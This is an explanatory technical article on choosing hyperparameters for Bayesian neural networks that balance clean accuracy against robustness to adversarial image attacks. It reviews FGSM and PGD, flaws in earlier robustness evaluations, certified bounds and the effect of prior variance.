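# Choosing hyperparameters for accuracy and adversarial robustness in Bayesian neural networks

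## Bayesian neural networks, adversarial attacks and the choice between two accuracies

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. Like other neural networks, it can fail under an adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. Training can make a network withstand such attacks, but this usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. How much accuracy is lost depends on hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the width of the starting distribution over weights or the share of altered images in the training data. Tuning them means comparing networks that are more accurate on ordinary inputs with networks that are more accurate on altered ones, and there is no standard measure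 for that comparison.

### From prior to mean prediction

Training starts from a prior, the distribution over weights that holds before any data come in. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), for instance, puts a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one on every weight of a small network that reads the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Each set of weights θ also gives the training data D a certain probability, the likelihood p(D | θ), which is high when a network with those weights assigns high probability to the right labels. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

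p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights in the light of the data. To classify a new input x, the network averages its predictions over the posterior. The exact average is an integral over all possible weights, which has no closed form for a neural network, so Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, estimate it from M sets of weights that they sample from the posterior:

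p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) · Σᵢ p(y | x, θᵢ), for i = 1, …, M

This is the mean prediction, a list of class probabilities, and the network's decision is the class with the highest probability. Because the average is of probabilities, not votes, the decision can differ from the majority vote. Suppose three sampled sets of weights give "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, and "dog" the rest. Two of the three favour cat, but cat's mean probability is 0.40, so the decision is dog.

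The main difficulty is computing the posterior, because Bayes' rule gives it only up to a constant that can't be computed for a large network. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) groups the workarounds into sampling and optimisation.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a sampling method that simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density. Each slide ends at a new set of weights, and in the long run these sets are distributed according to the true posterior. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and Izmailov and colleagues spread the computation over 512 specialised chips. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) put the practical limit for HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters.

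Mean-field variational inference optimises instead. It takes a simple stand-in q(θ), with an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the centres and widths until q lies as near to the posterior as so simple a shape can. Training does this by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)), with θ drawn from q

The first term, the expected log-likelihood, rewards a good fit to the labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the method doubles the number of parameters to learn, because every weight now needs a centre and a width. The approximation can also be rough, since q has one peak and the posterior of a neural network typically has many. Izmailov and colleagues found that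 the method's predictions were further from those of HMC than the predictions of an ensemble of separately trained networks were.

Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages the predictions from several passes, with each pass standing in for one sampled set of weights.

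### Attacks and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network misclassify it. The attack radius ε is the largest change allowed. For images, ε usually limits the change to each pixel, so ε = 8/255 allows each pixel's brightness to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

Why should such small changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a linear unit with n inputs, whose weights have average size m. Shift every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the output moves by ε·m·n. The change per pixel stays at ε however large the image is, while the effect grows with the number of pixels. For a digit of 784 pixels, with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the output moves by 3.92. Their attack on neural networks, the fast gradient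 sign method (FGSM), uses the same idea. It computes how the loss L responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

One such step sharply reduced the accuracy of the networks of the time. One network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits altered with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

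Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where s is the step size and Π pulls any point that has left the attack radius back inside it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they could not exclude isolated points that are far worse. They also turned the attack into a defence. Adversarial training runs PGD on the training images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions.

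Clean accuracy, C, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, A, is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the attack radius. A cannot exceed C, because the permitted perturbations include leaving the input unchanged. An attack such as PGD gives only an upper estimate of A, because it cannot try every perturbation, and a stronger attack may find errors that PGD missed. The attack radius used in testing (the test radius) may differ from the one used in training (the training radius), and a robust accuracy means little unless its test radius is also reported.

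Networks with no defence are much less accurate under attack than on clean images. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) trained one on MNIST that reached 99.8% clean accuracy and 17.6% under PGD at a test radius of 0.3. Another, trained on the SVHN photographs of house numbers, reached 99.3% clean accuracy and 0.4% under PGD at a radius of 0.03.

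### Why the two accuracies conflict

Adversarial training closes much of that gap but tends to lower clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small artificial problem in which this has to happen. The label y is +1 or −1, and one feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d other features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is almost useless by itself. But once η reaches 3/√d, the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

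An attacker can now move every feature by 2η towards the wrong label. The weak features are then centred on −η·y, and their average becomes strong evidence for the wrong class, while the first feature, at ±1, barely moves. A classifier that reads only the first feature gets 95% with or without the attack. Any classifier that does better on clean inputs must use the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ implies robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this problem. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The bound holds for every classifier, however much training data it has. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts that Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples in real images to similar features, which are predictive but easily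 disturbed.

Researchers disagree about how closely real images resemble the artificial problem. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in the standard image benchmarks, pictures from different classes are far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods rather than the data.

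A theorem from October 2026 supports that more hopeful view, within limits. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the classifier that makes the fewest errors on clean inputs with the one that makes the fewest under attacks of radius ε, with no restriction on the shape of either. Inside any bounded region, the distance between the two is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the first classifier's boundary is smooth. With a rich enough class of models, robustness to attacks of small radius therefore requires giving up little clean accuracy.

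This does not refute Tsipras and colleagues. The constant depends on the data distribution, and the theorem requires continuous densities, whereas the decisive feature in their artificial problem takes only two values. The bound also concerns the distance between boundaries, not the share of correct answers, and a small shift can greatly reduce accuracy if many inputs lie close to the boundary. The version for finite data needs on the order of (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples or more, where d is the number of dimensions. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10^1,176 examples, so it is hard to treat the theorem as a guarantee about any network trained in practice.

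A month later, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) published a less comforting result for finite data in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. When a small pocket of one class lies inside the other's region, a classifier can either erase the pocket and misclassify everything in it, or keep the pocket and leave every input near its edge open to attack. They prove that, for a range of attack radii, no classifier can attain both the best possible rate of clean error and the best possible rate of error under attack across all the problems they consider. The penalty may be mild. In their example, it is a factor of n^(1/24) for n training examples, or about 1.8 at a million examples, ignoring constants.

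In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 percentage points on the mildest of four benchmarks and 17.5 on the hardest. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Bayesian networks might be an exception. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that accuracy and robustness rise together under HMC, although Feng and colleagues reject the evidence that such networks are inherently robust.

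### Two networks and no ordering

Suppose that tuning has produced two networks. Network P has 94% clean and 48% robust accuracy, and network Q has 90% and 55%. If one in ten images is attacked in use, P will be right 89.4% of the time and Q 86.5%. If half are attacked, the figures are 71.0% and 72.5%. The choice therefore depends on how often attacks will happen and how much harm mistakes will do when they happen. A larger test set would give more precise estimates of the four accuracies, but it wouldn't provide either of these.

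Such pairs are easy to find in published work. Duesterwald and colleagues varied the training radius and the share of each training batch that they replaced with attacked images. On SVHN, a radius of 0.049 and a share of 48% gave 70.9% clean and 40.0% robust accuracy, while a radius of 0.032 and a share of 22% gave 85.6% and 38.3%. Most people would choose the second network, which has 14.7 points more clean accuracy and 1.7 points less robust accuracy, but that choice depends on how much they value robust accuracy relative to clean accuracy. The trade-off looks much worse in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), where putting more weight on clean images in training raised a large CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its robust accuracy from 48.27% to 46.63%.

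A search program trains a network at each candidate setting, measures the result on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training and separate from the test set that supplies the final figures) and keeps the best. This requires a rule for ranking any two networks. Ranking by a single accuracy is simple, but it matters whether that accuracy is measured on clean inputs or under attack. Zhang and colleagues tuned the amount of smoothing in a simple classifier on 400 simulated examples, once by validation error on clean inputs and once by validation error under attack. Tuning under attack gave lower error under attack, by a margin that grew with the attack radius, and clean error rose only modestly, at the larger radii.

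When we compare networks on both accuracies, we can rank only some pairs. Suppose we add a network R with 89% clean and 50% robust accuracy. Q beats R on both, so we can discard R however much we value robustness. P and Q remain and form the Pareto front, which is the set of networks that no other network equals or beats on both accuracies while beating them on at least one. Finding the front requires no judgement about the value of robustness, but it may leave dozens of networks. Bunzel deliberately stops there and reports the two accuracies side by side, arguing that any single number hides information. If a program has to return one network, someone must give it either a score that combines the two accuracies or a limit on one of them.

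## Measuring the robust accuracy of a Bayesian network

Tuning requires an estimate of robust accuracy, whether it uses a score that combines the two accuracies or a limit on either one. The estimate comes from an attack, and a weak attack makes it too high. Because the error varies from one network to the next, it can change their ranking and make tuning less reliable. In published work on Bayesian networks, the error has reached tens of percentage points.

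### Which loss the attack should raise

PGD needs a loss to raise. For an ordinary network this is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true label. A Bayesian network yields one such probability, pᵢ, for each of its M sampled sets of weights, and there are two ways to turn them into a single loss:

loss of the mean prediction = −log( (1/M) · Σᵢ pᵢ )

mean of the losses = (1/M) · Σᵢ (−log pᵢ)

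The network decides by its mean prediction, so an attack has to raise the first. The two are easy to confuse, and they come apart when the sampled networks disagree. Take a problem with two classes, two sampled networks and two perturbations that the attacker could choose:

| Perturbation | Probabilities of the true class | Mean prediction | Decision | Mean of the losses | Loss of the mean prediction |
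|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 and 0.02 | 0.505 | correct | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An attack that maximises the mean of the losses ends at the first perturbation, which fails, so the image is counted as robust even though an attack that maximises the loss of the mean prediction would find the second perturbation and succeed. The mean of the losses is misleading here because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. One badly wrong sampled network can therefore make the average loss large while the other still determines the predicted class.

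The gradients show the same thing. Write Lᵢ for the loss of the i-th sampled network. The gradient of the loss of the mean prediction is then

Σᵢ (pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ) · ∇Lᵢ

so each sampled network counts in proportion to the probability it still gives the true label. At the first perturbation the two shares are 0.98 and 0.02, and nearly all the effort goes into the network that is still right. The gradient of the mean of the losses gives each network a share of one half, which wastes half the effort on a network that the attack has already fooled. Feng and colleagues accordingly call averaged gradients the weaker attack for convex losses such as this one.

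The gradient an attack follows depends on how many sets of weights it samples. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) writes the gradient as a ratio of two averages over the posterior and points out that estimating both from samples biases the ratio. In the extreme case, the attack draws only one new set of weights at each step. The shares in the formula then disappear, and on average the attack follows the gradient of the mean of the losses. Arce and colleagues remove the bias with an estimator that adds randomly chosen corrections computed from larger samples. Feng and colleagues instead draw 10 sets of weights at each of 40 PGD steps, having found no need for more, and measure accuracy with 100 sets. Even with only 10 sets per step, the attack takes 400 gradient computations per image, ten times as many as the same attack on an ordinary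 network.

### The argument that averaging protects

Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that Bayesian networks resist gradient attacks without any special training. They start from the observation that images of digits occupy only a thin surface, the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Suppose a network is large enough, and has trained on enough data, that its loss is zero everywhere on this surface. The loss then doesn't change along the surface, so any gradient must be perpendicular to it. For every network with such a gradient, there is another that gives the same outputs on the surface and has the opposite gradient. Both fit the data equally well, so under a flat prior they have equal posterior probability. The gradients therefore cancel when we average over the posterior, and PGD has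 no direction to follow.

The cancellation was at first partly a conjecture. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues proved it in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* for infinitely wide networks whose data lie in a flat subspace. Such a network behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that depends on a kernel K(x, x′), which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs go together. The average prediction at x is a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training inputs xᵢ. In the simplest case the kernel depends only on the dot product, K(x, xᵢ) = g(x·xᵢ), and its slope in a direction v is

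g′(x·xᵢ) · (v·xᵢ)

If v is perpendicular to the subspace, v·xᵢ is zero for every training input, so the slope of the average prediction along v is also zero, regardless of the number of training examples. The effect is visible in finite networks. On a toy problem with data along a line in the plane, a network of 512 hidden units had an average gradient off the line of 0.013 under HMC at one noise setting, and 0.123 with ordinary training.

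The experiments on images seemed to support this. Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 MNIST digits at a test radius of 0.1. Their HMC network kept 96.0% accuracy under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, and a network trained by variational inference kept 93.6% and 93.8%. They also trained more than 1,000 Bayesian networks with different hyperparameters and measured how much FGSM could change their predictions. The more accurate HMC networks were also more robust, but with variational inference, the more accurate networks tended to be less robust.

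As a control in the same table, Carbone and colleagues shifted every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, which cut the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%. PGD could have chosen any of those random perturbations, so the network's robust accuracy was at most 85%, regardless of its accuracy under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the network trained by variational inference had 74.4% accuracy under noise, 83.4% under FGSM and 91.6% under PGD, so the more sophisticated attacks did less damage. Carbone and colleagues took the success of the noise as evidence that the gradients had vanished. They may well be right, but if so, the gradient attacks were not measuring robust accuracy. This is usually called gradient masking, which means that harmful perturbations exist but the gradient gives no useful direction towards them.

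### What was wrong with the attacks

Feng and colleagues checked the public code behind these results and found three faults. The first was that it used averaged gradients instead of the gradient of the loss of the mean prediction.

The second fault was a double softmax. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Standard attack software is designed to take raw scores and apply the softmax itself. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so it has already applied the softmax, and the software applies it again. With ten classes, this changes the true label's probability from 1 to 0.23 when the network is fully confident in that label, and from 0 to 0.085 when it is fully confident in a wrong one. The loss can then only range from 1.46 to 2.46, however well the attack is working, when it should range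 from zero to infinity. Feng and colleagues found this fault in all the earlier work whose code they examined.

The third was numerical. These networks produced very large raw scores. If the true class leads by 200, every other class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so the attack doesn't change the image, and the image counts as robust. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 when computing the perturbations, then tested the perturbed images on the original network.

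With the corrected attack, the accuracy of the HMC network on MNIST was 11.6% under FGSM and 2.2% under PGD, with 95.9% on clean images. These numbers need some care. Carbone and colleagues had used a test radius of 0.1 and 15 PGD steps, whereas the re-evaluation used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps. The fall from 97% to 2% therefore mixes the effect of the faults with that of a much stronger attack. Feng and colleagues also give some comparisons at an unchanged radius, which are better evidence about the faults themselves:

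| Network and data | Test radius | Faulty attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, MNIST | 0.1, then 0.3 | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, MNIST | 0.1, then 0.3 | 93.8% | 0.1% |
| HMC, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 40% | about 6% |
| Variational inference with a robustness penalty, MNIST | 0.16 | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference with a robustness penalty, MNIST | 0.3 | 3.6% | 0.04% |

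The Fashion-MNIST row is for 2021 code by Wicker and others, which had the double softmax and the averaged gradients. The penalty in the last two rows comes from 2021 work by Jiaru Zhang and others. Their attack used only one random set of weights at a time, and its step size was more than ten thousand times the attack radius, so every step moved each pixel to one end of its permitted range. The error at an unchanged radius ranges from under 4 points to about 34, which is uneven enough to easily reverse a ranking.

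Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks and attacked them with PGD. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, an HMC network had 0.6% accuracy under attack and an ordinary network had 1.1%. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.1, the HMC network had 6.7% and the ordinary one 8.0%. HMC takes too much compute on CIFAR-10, so they used variational inference there, which had 5.3% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 4.7% for ordinary training. At smaller radii, the choice of settings mattered more, but they still found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks.

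Bortolussi and colleagues have not withdrawn their claim. In later experiments, again at a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, they report 86.4% accuracy under PGD for HMC, with 91.4% clean accuracy. The same architecture reached 50.8% under PGD with variational inference and 33.4% with ordinary training. These figures are lower than those from 2020, but HMC is still far ahead. The journal version, which appeared in 2025 but was accepted before Feng and colleagues published, keeps the conclusion that accuracy and robustness rise together under HMC.

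However, Bortolussi and colleagues still define their attack by averaged gradients, which weakens it only against the Bayesian networks and so biases the comparison in favour of the claim. An ordinary network has only one set of weights, so the mean of the losses is the same as the loss of the mean prediction, and the attack is at full strength. Bortolussi and colleagues also tested ZOO, an attack that uses no gradients from inside the network, and the Bayesian networks held up better there too, which is some evidence in their favour. But ZOO estimates the gradient from how the loss changes when the input changes slightly, so it also fails to find a slope if the loss has gone numerically flat. I would therefore read 86.4% as a loose upper estimate.

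### What survives of the theory

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the theorem. The theorem, however, does not establish robustness. Under the theorem, the average gradient is zero at points on the data surface, but a perturbed image usually lies off that surface, where the gradient need not be zero. A function can be flat at one point and fall steeply a short distance away. Also, as Carbone and colleagues themselves observe, FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient with the right sign is as useful to an attacker as a large one.

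The theorem also requires infinite width and the exact posterior, neither of which is available in practice. Even under ideal conditions, it shows only that an attacker learns nothing from the average gradient at a clean image about which way to leave the data surface. A harmful perturbation could still exist nearby. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* that such arguments do not guarantee that a particular posterior is free of adversarial examples. Three of these four researchers also worked on both of the earlier papers.

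### What a faulty attack does to a search

Hidden gradients are worse in tuning than in a single evaluation, because a search looks for whatever raises its score. Let C be a network's clean accuracy and A its true robust accuracy. The attack ought to break a share C − A of the images. If the gradient is hidden on a fraction h of those, the search sees

measured robust accuracy = A + h · (C − A)

Suppose one hyperparameter setting gives a network with C = 90%, A = 45% and h = 0.1, so its measured robust accuracy is 49.5%. Another setting gives C = 96%, A = 5% and h = 0.6, so its measured robust accuracy is 59.6%. The search keeps the second network because its clean accuracy and measured robust accuracy are both higher, even though it fails under almost any competent attack.

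If h reaches 1, the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy. The two are then perfectly correlated across a set of networks, even if none of the networks is robust. This could also explain the pattern that Carbone and colleagues saw among their HMC networks, though the explanation is inferred from how the measurement works and neither group tested it. Still, tuning on that measurement would have rewarded hidden gradients along with any real robustness. The hidden gradients most likely come from settings that enlarge the raw scores, such as longer training.

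### Checks to run before tuning

Feng and colleagues end their review with seven recommendations. Together with the warning signs in the earlier results, they lead to the following checks:

1. Give the attack's loss function a prediction that puts probability 1 on the true label. The loss should be 0. With ten classes, a loss of 1.46 means that the software is applying a second softmax.
2. Attack the loss of the mean prediction, and increase the number of sampled weights until robust accuracy stops falling.
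3. Set batch normalisation layers to test mode, but leave dropout and other random parts of the network on. In training mode these layers rescale each input using the rest of its batch. Feng and colleagues found them in that mode in a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, where clean and attacked images went through in separate batches that the network could tell apart.
4. Record the gradients during the attack and count the images for which they are exactly zero. If there are many, rescale the raw scores.
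5. Run FGSM and random noise at the same radius. If either does more damage than PGD, something is wrong with PGD.
6. Increase the number of steps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) goes from 10 steps to 500, and two of the competing methods lose accuracy sharply on the way. A ranking made at 10 steps may not hold at 500.
7. Increase the test radius. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no network can do much better than guessing. If accuracy stays high, the attack is broken.
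8. If PGD still fails, attack one network with fixed weights from the posterior and try the resulting images on the full Bayesian network. Feng and colleagues did this for Smith and Gal's network by switching dropout off, because the gradients had faded during ordinary PGD. The attack that started from those images brought accuracy down to 2%.

Repeating all of these checks for every candidate in a search would take a lot of compute. But checking one typical network isn't enough, since the faults depend on the settings. A sensible compromise is to check networks from the extremes of the search range before the search starts, and the few best networks at the end.

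Testing networks that can abstain requires an additional attack. Feng and colleagues' PGD+ uses 40 steps to make the decision wrong and another 40 to make the network appear certain. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* has since used PGD+ alongside a 50-step PGD.

### What AutoAttack adds

PGD leaves several choices to the user, such as the step size, and a poor choice can make a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of attacks that needs no such tuning. It includes APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the set.

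Robust accuracy should be counted image by image across all attacks. If one attack breaks half the images and a second breaks the other half, robust accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but the true figure is zero. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) takes the lowest accuracy over several attacks, which is a looser estimate. The paper does, however, account for a step in its network with unreliable gradients by running APGD on smoother substitute models and adding Square Attack to expose images that only seem robust.

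Feng and colleagues did not need AutoAttack because plain PGD had already broken every network they trained. A stronger attack is needed only when a weaker one fails. In tuning, the interesting candidates are networks that resist PGD, and for them AutoAttack is worth the extra computation.

The software does not remove the difficulties specific to Bayesian networks. The user still has to give it the mean prediction over a fixed set of sampled weights, as if that were the output of a single network. The software also expects raw scores. The user can pass the logarithm of the mean prediction, which avoids the double softmax because applying a softmax to log-probabilities returns the original probabilities.

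### Certified bounds

A certificate bounds robust accuracy from below, where an attack bounds it from above. It proves that no perturbation within the radius changes the decision, and the share of test images that are correctly classified and have such a proof is the certified robust accuracy. The true value lies in between:

certified robust accuracy ≤ A ≤ robust accuracy under attack

For a Bayesian network, the proof must cover a range of weights as well as a range of inputs. Wicker and colleagues divide the weights into boxes and calculate, for each box, the lowest probability that any weights in it could give the true class for any permitted input. They then average these minima, weighting each by the posterior probability of its box.

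A network with one weight w shows the procedure. Let the probability of the true class be σ(w·x), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and let the attacker move x anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose the posterior puts 60% of its probability on weights between 1 and 2, and 30% on weights between 2 and 3. In the first box w·x is at least 0.9, so the probability is at least 0.711. In the second, w·x is at least 1.8 and the probability at least 0.858. For the remaining 10% of the posterior we assume the worst, a probability of zero. The mean prediction is then at least

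0.6 · 0.711 + 0.3 · 0.858 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.684

With two classes, anything above 0.5 is enough, so no attack in this range can change the decision. The proof doesn't use gradients, so it holds whether or not they are hidden.

On a traffic-sign task with two classes, Wicker and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0.81 on the mean predicted probability of the correct class for a speed-limit sign at a radius of 2/255, which proves that every image within that radius gets the right label. They also bounded the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior is robust. This probability can't replace robust accuracy, because the mean prediction can withstand a perturbation that fools some of the sampled networks.

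Certificates become looser as networks grow. If each of 5,000 independent weights stays within its interval with probability 0.999, the probability that they all do is only 0.7%. Wider intervals cover more of the posterior but lower the worst case inside each box. Wicker and colleagues could check networks of about 5,000 parameters in under a second, but they obtained useful bounds for one with 471,000 parameters only when they combined their method with adversarial training. In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) instead work backwards through the layers and report improvements of up to four orders of magnitude in both tightness and speed.

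A search that maximises certified accuracy also has a bias, because it favours networks that are easy to certify, and these are not always the most robust. Certified accuracy is most useful alongside accuracy under attack. If one network's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack at the same radius, the first is certainly more robust on those test images. But if one network has a certified accuracy of 30% and an accuracy under attack of 48%, and another has 35% and 52%, either could be more robust, and the search has to rely on the attack. This is usual at the radii that benchmarks use, because certificates hold only for much smaller perturbations, as Feng and colleagues note.

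## How the prior and the inference method affect robustness

Bayesian networks trained only on clean data fail at the usual test radii whatever their settings. Several settings do affect how steeply the output changes with the input, and a gentler slope should make a network harder to attack. Narrowing the prior seems the most direct way to reduce this slope because it limits the size of the weights, but there is only weak evidence that it improves robustness.

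### How prior variance limits the slope

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a single layer with weight matrix W, it equals the norm ‖W‖, the most that W can stretch any vector. Common activation functions, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increase distances. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) therefore gives this bound for a network of D layers:

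Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_D‖

A narrow prior keeps the norm of each weight matrix small. An n × n matrix of independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ has a norm of about 2σ√n. With a width of 400 and σ = 0.05, the norm is 2, so three such layers can magnify a change by at most 8. Halving σ reduces each norm to 1 and the three-layer bound to 1. On a 400-pixel image, an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.1 can produce a change of length 0.1 · √400 = 2, so the raw scores can move by at most 16 with σ = 0.05 and 2 with σ = 0.025. At a width of 1,600, σ = 0.05 gives a norm of 4 and a three-layer bound of 64, so the variance must be inversely proportional to the width to keep the bound constant.

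The product of the layer norms is often a very loose bound on the Lipschitz constant, but computing the exact constant is NP-hard and so impractical for large networks. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) estimates the constant for random networks, and a draw from a Gaussian prior is such a network. At a standard initialization scale, each square layer has a norm of about 2.8, so ten extra layers multiply the product by about 33,000. The true constant of a wide network without biases grows only like √(1 + ln L), where L is the number of hidden layers. This expression rises from 1 at L = 1 to 1.84 at L = 11. The true constant does still depend on σ, since halving every weight in three layers of a ReLU network without biases divides the output by exactly 8.

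In a network with batch normalisation, small weights don't ensure that the output changes slowly with the input. Batch normalisation rescales each feature, so halving the weights just before it leaves its output the same. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of such a network can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix has norm 1. The theorem applies to normalisation by the current batch. In test mode the layers divide by stored values instead, but small weights lead to small stored values, so the division still cancels much of a narrow prior's effect.

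### Why the posterior can be steeper than the prior

The bound applies to networks drawn from the prior, but predictions use the posterior, and training can greatly increase the layers' norms without making any single weight look unusual. Suppose every weight in the earlier 400 × 400 layer with σ = 0.05 shifts by 0.01, up or down, in a pattern that strengthens one direction. Each weight moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation, but the layer's norm rises from 2 to about 4.25. With three such layers, the bound rises from 8 to 77. The shift adds 3,200 to the KL divergence in the ELBO for each layer. With 60,000 training images, an improvement of 0.053 per image in the log-likelihood is enough to offset one layer's increase.

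Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, argue that under mean-field variational inference, a narrower prior lowers the upper bound on the slope of the posterior's mean prediction. They first show that this slope is at most the product of the average layer norms. This step requires the layers to be independent, as they are in the prior and the mean-field approximation but generally not in the true posterior. They then argue that every weight's mean and variance shrink along with the prior variance. But their proof changes one weight at a time and holds the others at their old values. When all the weights adjust together, maximizing the ELBO guarantees only that the sum of all squared means and variances does not grow as the prior narrows, so one layer's norm can still rise.

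### Prior variance under attack

Blaas and Roberts also ran the experiment, training small networks with three hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units on 5,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, at four prior variances. They attacked 1,000 test images with 20 steps of PGD at a test radius of 0.1, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They estimated each Lipschitz constant as the steepest slope of the raw scores between any two test images, which is a lower bound on the true constant.

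| | Variance 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: Lipschitz constant, prior | 0.0 | 0.9 | 126.2 | 13,416.7 |
| MNIST: Lipschitz constant, posterior | 0.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| MNIST: clean accuracy | 10% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| MNIST: accuracy under attack | 10.0% | 23.6% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| MNIST: loss under attack | 2.3 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 18.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST: clean accuracy | 8.8% | 83.4% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
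| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy under attack | 8.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST: loss under attack | 2.3 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 17.5 |

In theory, multiplying the prior variance by ten multiplies the weights by √10, which makes the output of a network with four weight matrices about 100 times steeper. Networks drawn from the prior match this prediction. Raising the variance from 0.1 to 10 increases the Lipschitz constant about 15,000-fold under the prior but only ninefold under the posterior. At a variance of 0.1, the posterior is four times as steep as the prior, because the network couldn't have fitted the digits otherwise.

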